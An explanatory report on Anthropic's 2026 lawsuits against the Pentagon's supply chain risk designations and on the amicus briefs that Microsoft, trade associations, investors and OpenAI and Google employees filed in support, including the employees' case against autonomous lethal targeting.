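# The coalition that backed Anthropic against the Pentagon in 2026

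## The dispute, the two lawsuits and who filed briefs

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, sued the US government in two courts on 9 March 2026. Days earlier, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War) had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that buying from the company endangers national security. The designation shuts a supplier out of defense work, and the government had never before applied it to an American company. The Pentagon made the designation after Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions in its contract terms, which bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning killing by weapons that no person controls.

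Outsiders soon began filing briefs with the courts, nearly all of them supporting Anthropic. They included Microsoft, technology trade associations, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and retired military officers. The groups filed separately and did not all want the same thing, though in April one commentator, the lawyer Daniel Dobrygowski, called such supporters an "otherwise unlikely coalition".

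### From a contract clause to a blacklist

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what came next is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the San Francisco case. The Pentagon had its own version of the model, Claude Gov, with fewer usage rules than the commercial product. By January 2026 those rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

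In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon started talking about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" term, which would let it and its contractors use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its rules but kept the two restrictions, on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led many of the talks for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and Anthropic feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also did not think Claude was reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

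The dispute was over whether an AI model's developer or the military that buys it should decide which uses are safe. Lin declined to answer that question. No one in court disputed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. The lawsuits concern what else the government did.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The disagreement became public over the next few weeks through press reports, a newspaper interview, and a long essay by Amodei that touched on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the "all lawful uses" term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon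 might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law under which it could declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable, an inconsistency Lin later counted against the government.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted.

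At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted a directive on social media ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a second directive, which instructed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, Hegseth's directive meant that a firm running its customer service chatbot on Claude could no longer sell anything to the armed forces.

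The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Michael approved a four-page risk memorandum, essentially arguing that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received two letters announcing designations on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March.

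### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth's two letters cited different laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic could not have put everything before one judge. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a hearing diary for the legal publication Lawfare, explains that challenges under the second law have to go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

The letter behind the San Francisco case designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress enacted that law out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin set out the law's limits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*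 (2026). The defense secretary may exclude a supplier from "covered systems" and from supplying components for them. These systems include computer systems for intelligence work, for commanding forces and for weapons. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

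Section 3252 does not cover other federal agencies or a contractor's unrelated business. At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer agreed that a contractor could even use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license to write software for a Pentagon national security system without breaching the designation.

The section 4713 designation rests on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Anthropic (2026) petitioned the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit directly for review of the designation. According to the court's order of 8 April, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude from its systems, and forbidden other contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Contractors remained free to use Claude for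 other customers. One contested point was whether the Pentagon's security interest was urgent enough to allow the shortened procedure in the statute.

The two designations therefore overlap considerably, but a victory in one court would leave the other designation standing. The San Francisco case was also broader, because Anthropic used it to challenge the presidential directive and the Hegseth directive as well, neither of which cited a statute, and sought an injunction against 17 agencies. The government's lawyer conceded that the broadest part of the Hegseth directive, its ban on all commercial activity, had "absolutely no legal effect at all", but would not agree to a court order against it. By then, customers had already begun to pull back.

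Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for it on most of its claims on 27 August. The Washington appeals court refused a stay on 8 April. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting, and that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case.

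### What an outsider's brief can do

An amicus brief is a written argument filed by someone who is not a party to the case. Those who file one are called amici, short for *amici curiae*, Latin for "friends of the court". They are not witnesses, so they are not cross-examined, and a judge may ignore their arguments.

Courts admit amicus briefs easily, so admission is weak evidence that a judge found a brief persuasive. AAP (2026), the publishers' association, summarized the case law when it asked to take part in another AI lawsuit in the same district court. It said that judges have "broad discretion" and use it with "great liberality", and that an amicus need only show that its help would be useful or otherwise desirable. Lin (2026) admitted the first five briefs on 12 March in *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* and let anyone else file on the injunction without asking permission. The Washington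 judges admitted all twelve briefs they had received with the stay motion. They later refused James Lakner, who had sent a single page, and the Human Flag Association, which had missed the deadline.

Timing matters more. Every brief filed in March concerned temporary relief. A preliminary injunction is a court order that blocks a government action while the lawsuit runs its course, and Anthropic asked Lin for one. A stay suspends an order or decision while a court reviews it, and Anthropic asked the Washington judges to stay the section 4713 designation. (Courts can stay their own orders too. Lin held back the injunction for seven days so that the government could go to a higher court.)

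The tests for the two are close relatives. For an injunction, under the Supreme Court's *Winter* decision of 2008, Anthropic had to show

- that it was likely to win the case,
- that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime,
- that the balance of hardships favored it, and
- that an injunction would serve the public interest.

Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a court deciding whether to grant a stay considers whether the applicant has made a "strong showing" that it will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without one, whether a stay would injure the other side, and where the public interest lies. When the other side is the government, the last two parts of either test merge into one.

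Third parties can contribute most on the public interest. Anthropic could document its own losses, and did so with three deals worth over $180 million that collapsed close to signing. It was poorly placed to speak for military readiness, small software firms or frank talk among AI researchers at other companies. In granting the injunction, Lin wrote that amici had "credibly described significant harms", and cited retired officers, AI employees and a group of app developers. In Washington, this part of the test decided the stay request. The judges refused the stay on the balance of harms, without deciding who was likely to win. They weighed one company's finances against judicial interference with military supply during an armed conflict.

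By April in Washington, and by June in San Francisco, the question was whether the government had broken the law, so legal argument mattered more in the later briefs. Accounts of harm were still relevant. To prove First Amendment retaliation (government punishment for speech that the Constitution protects), a plaintiff must show, among other things, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking. People in the same industry can tell the court something about that effect.

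### The filers and the count

The briefs in three rounds of filing can be counted using the online Washington docket and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, which lists the San Francisco entries up to 16 March. The dates below show when each group first submitted its brief in that round, in some cases attached to a request for permission to file.

| Filer | San Francisco, March | Washington, stay stage | Washington, merits | Side |
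|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of OpenAI and Google, in their personal capacities | 9 March | 13 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
| Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cato Institute and two other groups | 9 March | 12 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
| Microsoft | 10 March | – | – | Anthropic |
| Former service secretaries and retired senior officers | 10 March | 12 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
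| Alan Rozenshtein, law professor | 11 March | 13 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
| Freedom Economy Business Association and like-minded investors | 13 March | 13 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
| Catholic moral theologians and ethicists | 13 March | 16 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
| TechNet and other technology trade associations | 13 March | 16 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
| Former senior national security officials | 13 March | 16 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
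| ACT, a trade group for app developers | 13 March | 17 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
| American Federation of Government Employees, a union | 13 March | – | – | Anthropic |
| Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Progress, and other policy groups and writers | – | 12 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
| American Civil Liberties Union and Center for Democracy & Technology | – | 16 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
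| 149 former judges and the Democracy Defenders Fund | – | 17 March | 22 April | Anthropic |
| Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation | – | – | 22 April | Anthropic |
| Leon Panetta, former defense secretary, and the Institute for Security and Technology | – | – | 22 April | Anthropic |
| Faith Family Technology Network | – | – | 22 April | Anthropic |
| Joel Thayer, America First Policy Institute | – | – | 23 April | Government |
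| Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now and other rights groups | 13 March | – | – | Neither |

In San Francisco, eleven briefs supported Anthropic and one supported neither party. In Washington, twelve supported Anthropic at the stay stage. On the merits, fifteen supported Anthropic and one supported the government. All twelve groups from the stay stage filed again on the merits, along with three new ones.

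Across the three rounds, 17 groups filed 38 briefs supporting Anthropic, but the total overstates the amount of separate argument because some groups reused their briefs. The OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief of exactly 3,282 words at both Washington stages, and ACT filed one of exactly 2,103 words at both. Other groups reworked theirs, including the trade associations, whose brief grew from 2,459 words to 5,961.

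Few briefs are on record for the government, but the record for March is incomplete. The San Francisco entries end on 16 March, a day before Lin's deadline for opponents of the injunction. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) described the filings on 23 March as "overwhelmingly" on the company's side and mentioned none for the government. It also left out several of Anthropic's supporters, so it suggests, but does not establish, that no one filed for the government. There is less doubt about Washington, where the government's supporters had until 6 May to file, two weeks longer than Anthropic's, and only Thayer did.

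More briefs followed in San Francisco in June, when both sides asked Lin for final judgment. At least six supported Anthropic. TechNet filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026) on 16 June, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance filed a brief the same day, which it announced in *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026). FIRE filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) on 17 June, with the same four partners as in March. ACT, now writing as the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), filed again, as did 38 AI employees and the 149 former judges. The rights groups that had filed in support of neither party in March did so again on 24 June. Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026) named one new member, the Dutch research center SOMO.

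### Whether the groups acted together

No one filed a document in either lawsuit on behalf of all the supporters. Filers who used the word "coalition" meant a smaller group. TechNet (2026) called itself and three other trade associations "a broad coalition", and Tech Justice Law used the word for the groups that supported neither side.

Microsoft and the trade associations are the only clear case of supporters sharing lawyers. In San Francisco, Warrington Parker filed briefs for both on 13 March, and three more lawyers, Sharmistha Das, Alexandra Barbee-Garrett and Stephanie Crawford, asked the court for permission to appear for both. The cover of the associations' June brief lists the lawyers' firm as Crowell & Moring. Microsoft and the associations very likely knew about each other's briefs while they were being prepared, but it isn't unusual for a company and its industry's associations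 to share lawyers. In Washington, a different lawyer filed each of the fifteen merits briefs supporting Anthropic.

The speed of the first filings might also suggest planning. The OpenAI and Google employees and the FIRE group both had briefs ready on 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, so their lawyers must have started work before then. Anthropic may have told them in advance, or they may have foreseen a lawsuit from the ten days of headlines after the directives.

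Two odd docket entries are probably clerical errors. A corrected entry of 28 April adds the Institute for Progress, which is also on the policy groups' brief, to the investors' brief and drops an investment firm, Omidyar Network. A San Francisco entry of 13 March names Anthropic as the party asking to file an amicus brief, but the lawyer who submitted the request, Stacey Leyton, entered an appearance for the government employees' union that same day and then filed the union's brief. Lin accepted the union's brief and closed the 13 March request as moot.

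Court dockets wouldn't record private conversations, so none of this rules them out. Commercial ties are easier to establish. Lima-Strong and Hendrix noted that Microsoft has a strategic partnership with Anthropic, and Anthropic's own disclosure to the San Francisco court listed Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates. Of the three, only Microsoft filed a brief in its own name in March or April.

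## Microsoft, the technology trade associations and investors

Microsoft supplies the Pentagon with cloud computing and AI, and had built Anthropic's models into some of the products it offers there. The brief it asked to file on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, was therefore partly about its own contracts. Microsoft (2026) described itself as "directly impacted" by the section 3252 designation. The trade associations made a similar case for hundreds of other companies, and a group of investors argued that the government had threatened their freedom to back companies whose values they share. Most of these briefs are about harm to businesses other than Anthropic, and they contain very little about surveillance or weapons.

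### Microsoft's request for a pause

The Hegseth directive gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude. The designation letter that followed took effect immediately and gave contractors no transition period. Microsoft argued that if the Pentagon needed six months, so did the companies whose products it was using. Microsoft asked Lin to suspend the designation for existing contracts while she considered Anthropic's case, so that contractors could keep using Anthropic's products.

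Microsoft said that without a pause, a contractor would have to search its Pentagon contracts for every Anthropic product that it delivered or relied on. It would then have to remove those products, rebuild whatever depended on them, and confirm that the new version still met the contract. Where no substitute existed, it would have to ask the Pentagon to change the contract or grant a waiver. Microsoft warned that this could delay Pentagon technology purchases and "potentially hamper U.S. warfighters". This was a shrewd argument to make to a judge weighing the public interest, because it made military readiness a reason to side with Anthropic.

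However, Microsoft did not say which of its Pentagon products contained Claude, how many contracts were at stake or what replacing it would cost. Removing a component from finished software is usually expensive, so the general claim is easy to believe, but Lin had only Microsoft's word for the scale of the problem.

Microsoft also worried about the precedent. The only public designation it could find under related law was a July 2025 order against Acronis AG, a foreign company. If the government could suddenly forbid a component it had long accepted, Microsoft argued, companies would reconsider whom they worked with and whether to sell to the government at all. It listed questions that even its own lawyers could not answer, such as whether a contractor could still use Claude for tasks incidental to a Pentagon contract.

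Microsoft noted that section 3252 concerns an "adversary" and sets out procedures, but it asked only for time while Lin decided whether the Pentagon should have followed them. It left the central legal questions to others and did not argue that the government had violated the First Amendment or that Anthropic was likely to win.

### The settlement Microsoft hoped for

Microsoft's "most important" reason for a pause was to give Anthropic and the Pentagon time to negotiate. Microsoft wrote that the two sides "appear to agree on core issues", and pointed to OpenAI's recent agreement with the Pentagon as evidence that a deal was possible. It did not say that Anthropic should get the terms it had asked for, so a settlement on OpenAI's terms would also have met Microsoft's request.

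Microsoft opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, which is close to Anthropic's first restriction. On weapons, it wrote that AI should not "start a war without human control", but Anthropic's second restriction covers much more than that. If human leaders started a war and a drone running on Claude then picked out and killed a target with no person in control, this would violate Anthropic's contract terms but would be consistent with Microsoft's statement.

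Microsoft also did not say that a supplier should be able to write such limits into a military contract, the issue in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It called its position "consistent with the law" and said the government respected that position. An official who wanted the "all lawful uses" term could probably have agreed with all of this.

Microsoft had written its brief in support of a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts only until a fuller hearing. But the same day, Lin scheduled a hearing on a preliminary injunction for 24 March. Lin gave the injunction's supporters until 13 March to file, and Clearinghouse lists a second Microsoft filing on that date.

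Microsoft filed nothing in Washington. It is less clear whether it filed again in the San Francisco court in June. No June brief from Microsoft has been found, but Clearinghouse's summary of that round lists unnamed "private companies" among the filers.

Microsoft got part of what it wanted. Lin's injunction suspended the section 3252 designation from early April, but the section 4713 designation stayed in force. Negotiations had not settled the San Francisco case before Lin decided it in August. In the final judgment, Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive areas.

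### The trade associations

Four associations filed together:

- TechNet, a network of technology executives
- the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA)
- the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)
- the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI)

TechNet said the trade associations behind a March brief to the Washington judges represent hundreds of companies, many of them Pentagon contractors. In the brief, which CCIA (2026) published, the associations' lawyer certified that no one else could offer the perspective of technology companies that sell to the government. ACT, whose members also include Pentagon contractors, filed in the same court the next day.

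By April, the associations had gone much further than Microsoft. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they asked the Washington appeals court to set aside the section 4713 designation and called the Pentagon's national security reasons a pretext.

The trade associations' most distinctive argument was about how the government buys technology. Since 1994, Congress has told federal agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, which saves the government the cost of designing and testing its own. Agencies generally accept the seller's ordinary terms, adding only clauses that are required by law or customary in the trade. The associations argued that Anthropic's usage rules were commercial terms of this kind, and that no procurement law lets an agency treat a disagreement over such terms as a supply chain risk.

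The argument is good because it would protect any supplier, whatever its product or politics. The associations objected to the penalty. Their argument doesn't show that the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's terms, and they didn't claim that it did. An agency that dislikes a seller's terms can normally refuse to buy. If it can also label the seller a danger to the country, sellers will face that threat in every later negotiation.

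The associations then went through the procedure in section 4713. They said that the Pentagon had failed to

- consider any available risk assessment before recommending the designation,
- give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond,
- consider less intrusive measures, and
- limit the designation to a particular purchase or class of purchases.

They added that the shortened procedure the Pentagon had used keeps most of these requirements and only postpones the notice. They also compared the designation to debarment, the formal process for banning a contractor from government work. Debarment requires notice, an opportunity to respond and a written decision, and the government may not use it as punishment.

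As evidence of pretext, the associations cited the Pentagon's sworn statement that it was still working to "assess the potential risk" of hidden flaws in Anthropic's models. They added that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the allegedly dangerous product for six months. They also argued that the Washington judges had the power to review the designation immediately, because otherwise a company might carry the label indefinitely without being able to challenge it in court.

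### What compliance cost, and what the associations could prove

According to the associations, replacing Claude is much harder than uninstalling an application. Their members use it to write code, test products against government security standards and find vulnerabilities. Code written with Claude ends up inside other software, and a company often cannot tell which lines Claude wrote. A contractor therefore has to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" Some members told the associations that replacing Claude would take at least six months, and many had found no workable substitute for some tasks.

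In these claims, the associations specified kinds of work but did not name a company or give a price. They described their members' experience in a lawyer's brief, so the account was unsworn.

The bigger problem is in the June brief, where TechNet and its partners wrote that the Pentagon was now enforcing the section 3252 designation through its contracts, although Lin had suspended that designation about two months earlier. They reused much of the April text, replacing "Section 4713" with "Section 3252" and describing the same compliance work in nearly the same words. Any costs contractors were still incurring in June probably came mostly from the section 4713 designation, which the San Francisco court had no power to review.

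The two laws also differ in scope. In June the associations called section 3252 "narrow", but then said that the designation covered both what contractors deliver and how they build it. They explained this by saying that the Pentagon had applied the designation to all its purchases, whatever the statute allowed. That supports their claim that the Pentagon broke the law, but a court can't tell from it how much of the cost came from section 3252.

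The associations were also afraid for themselves. In June they warned that federal purchasing would come to depend on "political favor rather than the rule of law" and that companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. The warning is plausible, though they named no company that had given up government work.

The trade associations' free speech argument was the weakest part of both briefs. They called Claude "an expressive product" and suggested, in conditional terms, that making contractors remove it could amount to compelled speech. A contractor that swaps one AI model for another in a logistics program is not obviously expressing anything. The associations also repeated Anthropic's retaliation argument, which is stronger. Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, joined the FIRE brief that developed the retaliation argument at length.

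### ACT and the small developers

ACT represents small software developers. ACT | The App Association's *ACT Files Amicus Briefs in Anthropic v. Dept of War* (2026) explained that Anthropic had concentrated on the First Amendment, so ACT would address the practical problems. Its president, Morgan Reed, had earlier said in ACT | The App Association's *ACT Urges District Court to Grant Injunction* (2026) that innovation and investment "abhor uncertainty". A two-person firm generally can't pay lawyers to work out what an ambiguous order means, as Microsoft can, and it has no spare staff to rewrite its code when the government turns against a supplier.

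The most concrete material is in the June brief of the Association for Competitive Technology, as ACT now calls itself. It offered scenarios based on conversations with its members:

- A two-person startup sells logistics software to a large Pentagon contractor. It wrote all of its testing software with Claude Code, and nothing in the product it ships reveals this.
- A defense contractor's programmer uses more than 800 open-source packages, and cannot know whether the volunteers who maintain them used Claude Code.
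- A supplier rents a project management tool from another company, whose engineers rebuilt the interface with Claude Code last quarter. The supplier has no right to ask how they did it.

Each case presents the same difficulty. Code from Claude Code is plain text, like code typed by a person, and ACT said that no tool can reliably detect it. A firm could therefore break a ban on Claude-written code and have no way to find out.

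The legal danger was smaller than these scenarios suggest, at least under section 3252. The government's lawyer had already conceded in March that contractors could use Claude Code to write software for national security systems. ACT acknowledged the government's other concession, that the Hegseth directive did not by itself impose obligations. But it argued that confusion does damage anyway, because a large contractor protecting its Pentagon business may tell its suppliers to drop Claude whatever the law says. That seems right, since a small firm cannot easily win a legal argument with its biggest customer.

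Some of ACT's other examples are weaker. It asked whether a programmer who uses Claude Code to write medical records software could create legal trouble for a hospital under contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs, but neither designation covered that department's contracts. ACT also contrasted the Pentagon's haste with the treatment of a communications equipment maker that Congress singled out in 2018, after which regulators held public consultations in 2020 and 2022. Neither section 3252 nor section 4713 requires public consultation, so the comparison shows only that the government has been more careful before.

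### One contractor under three orders

A hypothetical software company with three products illustrates the practical effect of the government's orders. The first is a planning tool with Claude built in, which runs inside a military command system. The second is a payroll program for an ordinary Pentagon office, which the company's programmers are writing with Claude Code. The third is a Claude chatbot for a chain of shoe stores.

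| Product | Hegseth directive, read literally | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tool for a military command system | Cut all ties with Anthropic | Remove Claude | Remove Claude |
| Payroll program for a Pentagon office | Cut all ties with Anthropic | Probably unaffected | Stop using Claude Code for this contract |
| Chatbot for shoe stores | Cut all ties with Anthropic | Unaffected | Unaffected |

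Under the Hegseth directive, the company may not conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic because it does business with the military, regardless of the products involved, so the shoe stores lose their chatbot. The directive did not explain how to comply. The government had conceded that the ban had no legal effect, but in June the associations were still asking whether a formal version was coming. They wanted to know, for instance, whether a cloud company that hosts Claude alongside dozens of other models could keep offering it to customers with no government connection. In August, Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott" and set it aside.

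The section 3252 designation applies through clauses in Pentagon contracts for technology that is part of a covered system or supports one. The planning tool clearly fits that description. Once the Pentagon applied the designation to the contract, the company would have to say how it planned to reduce the risk, wait for any changes the Pentagon chose to make to the contract, and rebuild the tool without Claude. An ordinary payroll program should fall outside the law. Microsoft was less sure where the law's limits lay, and warned that officials could read the definitions to cover products that "merely use or make available" Anthropic's technology.

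The section 4713 designation affects more of the company's work. As the associations read the purchasing rules, it applies to anything a contractor uses to perform the contract, including tools the Pentagon never receives. The programmers would therefore have to stop using Claude Code on the payroll program, even if the finished product contained no AI. When bidding for new contracts, the company would have to plan the work without Claude or ask for a waiver. The designation does not affect the store chatbot, because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) describes a ban on using Anthropic as a subcontractor for Pentagon work.

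The timetable came from a memorandum that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed on 6 March. It gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, and gave contractors 180 days, until early September, to confirm in writing that they had complied. Davies ruled out ordinary waivers. She alone could grant a temporary exemption, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", and only if the part of the Pentagon using the product submitted a plan showing that it had no viable alternative. The associations said that in practice officials were demanding action within days or weeks.

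After the rulings of August and September, only the section 4713 designation still binds the company. It has to take Claude out of the planning tool and give its payroll programmers a different coding tool, but it can keep the chatbot. The hardest problem is code that Claude wrote before March, because the company may not be able to identify it but would still have to sign a statement that it had complied.

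### The values-led investors

The Freedom Economy Business Association filed with a group of investors who choose companies partly for their principles. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists among the investors Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Candide Group, Mission Driven Finance, Pluralize Capital and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, an investor group with religious roots, along with individuals such as John O'Farrell. By 22 April, Adasina Social Capital and a union, the American Federation of Teachers, had joined them.

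In their April brief, as summarized by their lawyers at Norton Law (2026), the investors argued that the Pentagon had exceeded its authority by punishing Anthropic well beyond defense contracting, and violated the First Amendment by targeting the company's views on how people should use AI. They added that investors need predictable procedures and reliable information to decide where to put their money.

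Unlike the other briefs, this one made a claim about the investors' own rights. The investors argued that investing in a company because of its principles is a form of association, which the First Amendment protects. On their view, allowing the government to ruin a company for its principles also harms people who invest on that basis.

The investors went further into questions of principle than Microsoft or the trade associations did, but their injury is harder to identify. The government did not forbid anyone to buy shares in Anthropic, and the Hegseth directive applied to companies that do business with the military. An investor with no military business could suffer only indirectly, through a fall in the value of an investment or a reluctance to back outspoken companies. Norton Law described how the investors choose companies but did not say whether any investor owned a stake in Anthropic.

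Fortune (2026) spoke to six Anthropic investors in early March and found that their opinions of the dispute differed. One was disappointed that the parties were discussing national security matters publicly. The investors had a great deal to lose if the company held firm, because it had recently raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

### Google, Amazon and Apple

Some reports overstated Anthropic's corporate support. Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute* said that Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had all filed briefs. Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump administration's unprecedented attack on Anthropic sparks Silicon Valley chaos* said more vaguely that the four companies publicly supported the lawsuit, and attributed this to the BBC.

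The court records for March and April support only the claim about Microsoft. Clearinghouse's list of San Francisco filings extends past the 13 March deadline for briefs supporting Anthropic and includes none from Google, Amazon or Apple. None of the three companies filed at either stage in Washington. The San Francisco record for June is less complete, but the reports concerned the first round of briefs.

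The mistake may have come from confusing companies with people and groups connected to them. Google employees signed a brief, but in their personal capacities. Before Anthropic sued, trade groups representing Google, Apple and other companies had also asked Trump to reconsider, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported.

Membership in a trade group is weak evidence that a company supported a particular brief. TechNet and its partners described their organizations to the courts without naming any members. They also disclosed that no one except the associations, "their members, or their counsel" had paid for the briefs, which leaves open whether a company such as Google contributed. A member might also have objected to the briefs or ignored them.

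Google and Amazon had a financial reason to help. Anthropic told the Washington court that Google and Amazon Web Services each owned at least 10% of its stock. At the valuation Fortune reported, a 10% stake would have been worth $38 billion. Anthropic did not list Microsoft, but the disclosure would not have shown a stake below 10%.

Google and Amazon, which had the largest disclosed stakes in Anthropic, kept quiet, while the company that spoke up had a smaller stake or none. Google and Amazon may have thought that judges would discount a brief from a major shareholder, or they may not have wanted to oppose the government in their own names. Google also had a competing interest, since it makes its own AI models and could pick up business that Anthropic lost.

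The briefs from companies and associations are worth considering despite the filers' commercial interest, because contractors know more about their own products than anyone else in the case. Microsoft also took some risk by publicly opposing an important customer, though it limited that risk by asking only for a pause and stressing its support for the military.

The briefs are weak evidence that the technology industry shared Anthropic's views on surveillance and weapons. The trade associations and ACT defended a supplier's right to fair treatment without saying whether Anthropic's two restrictions were wise. A company willing to sell the Pentagon an AI model for autonomous weapons could have signed either brief.

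## Employees of OpenAI and Google

A group of engineers and researchers at OpenAI and Google defended both of Anthropic's restrictions, which Microsoft and the trade associations avoided doing. The group filed its brief in San Francisco on 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued. Its members build the same kind of AI model as Anthropic, and they told the court that such models were not fit to choose whom to kill and should not be used to watch the American public. The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

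The employees all signed the brief in a personal capacity, so it did not commit either company. OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, and Google signed one on 27 April. Both deals contain a version of the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic had refused.

### Who signed

Sources give the number of signatories as 37, 38 or nearly 50. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* and MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* both give 37 for the March filing. The version filed in San Francisco in June had 38. The docket of Anthropic's Washington case gives no number for the April version.

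Lima-Strong and Hendrix gave the figure of "nearly 50" on 23 March, but it is probably a mistake. If it were right, about ten people would have had to withdraw before June. The Decoder reported that nearly 50 OpenAI employees had signed a separate open letter in February, and the two documents are easy to confuse.

Besides Dean, the signatories Gizmodo named include a security engineer at OpenAI, a software engineer at Google and a director of product at Google Labs. People in such jobs know how AI models behave and fail. They have no special knowledge of how armed forces choose targets or what surveillance law allows, so the brief deserves less weight on those subjects than on AI models.

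The brief is also more credible because OpenAI and Google stood to gain customers from Anthropic's trouble. But employees of every AI company have an interest in stopping the government from blacklisting AI companies. The 37 were volunteers who already agreed with one another, so the brief isn't evidence of what most researchers at either company thought.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed the brief for the employees. According to its *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026), the employees called the concerns behind the two restrictions "legitimate and widely recognized within our scientific community". They accepted that there were "various ways to establish these guardrails" and insisted only that the guardrails exist, so an OpenAI employee could sign without condemning OpenAI's own deal.

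### Lethal targeting without human control

The employees wrote that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". This does not rule out AI that helps a person choose a target, or autonomous weapons in the future if the technology becomes good enough.

The technical case rests on well-known weaknesses of current AI models. A model learns from examples and becomes less predictable when it meets something unlike them. War often produces such situations, because smoke hides things, sensors break and the enemy tries to deceive. A model can also appear just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so there may be no warning that an autonomous weapon should hold fire. Besides recognizing a target, someone has to judge whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive, which can depend on facts that sensors don't record.

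Even a very accurate system can make many fatal mistakes. Suppose a drone watches 10,000 people, 100 of them enemy fighters, and classifies fighters and civilians correctly 99% of the time. It will identify 99 of the fighters, but it will also misidentify 1% of the 9,900 civilians, or 99 people, so half of those it marks to be killed would be civilians. At 99.9% accuracy, the share falls to about 9%, or about ten civilians.

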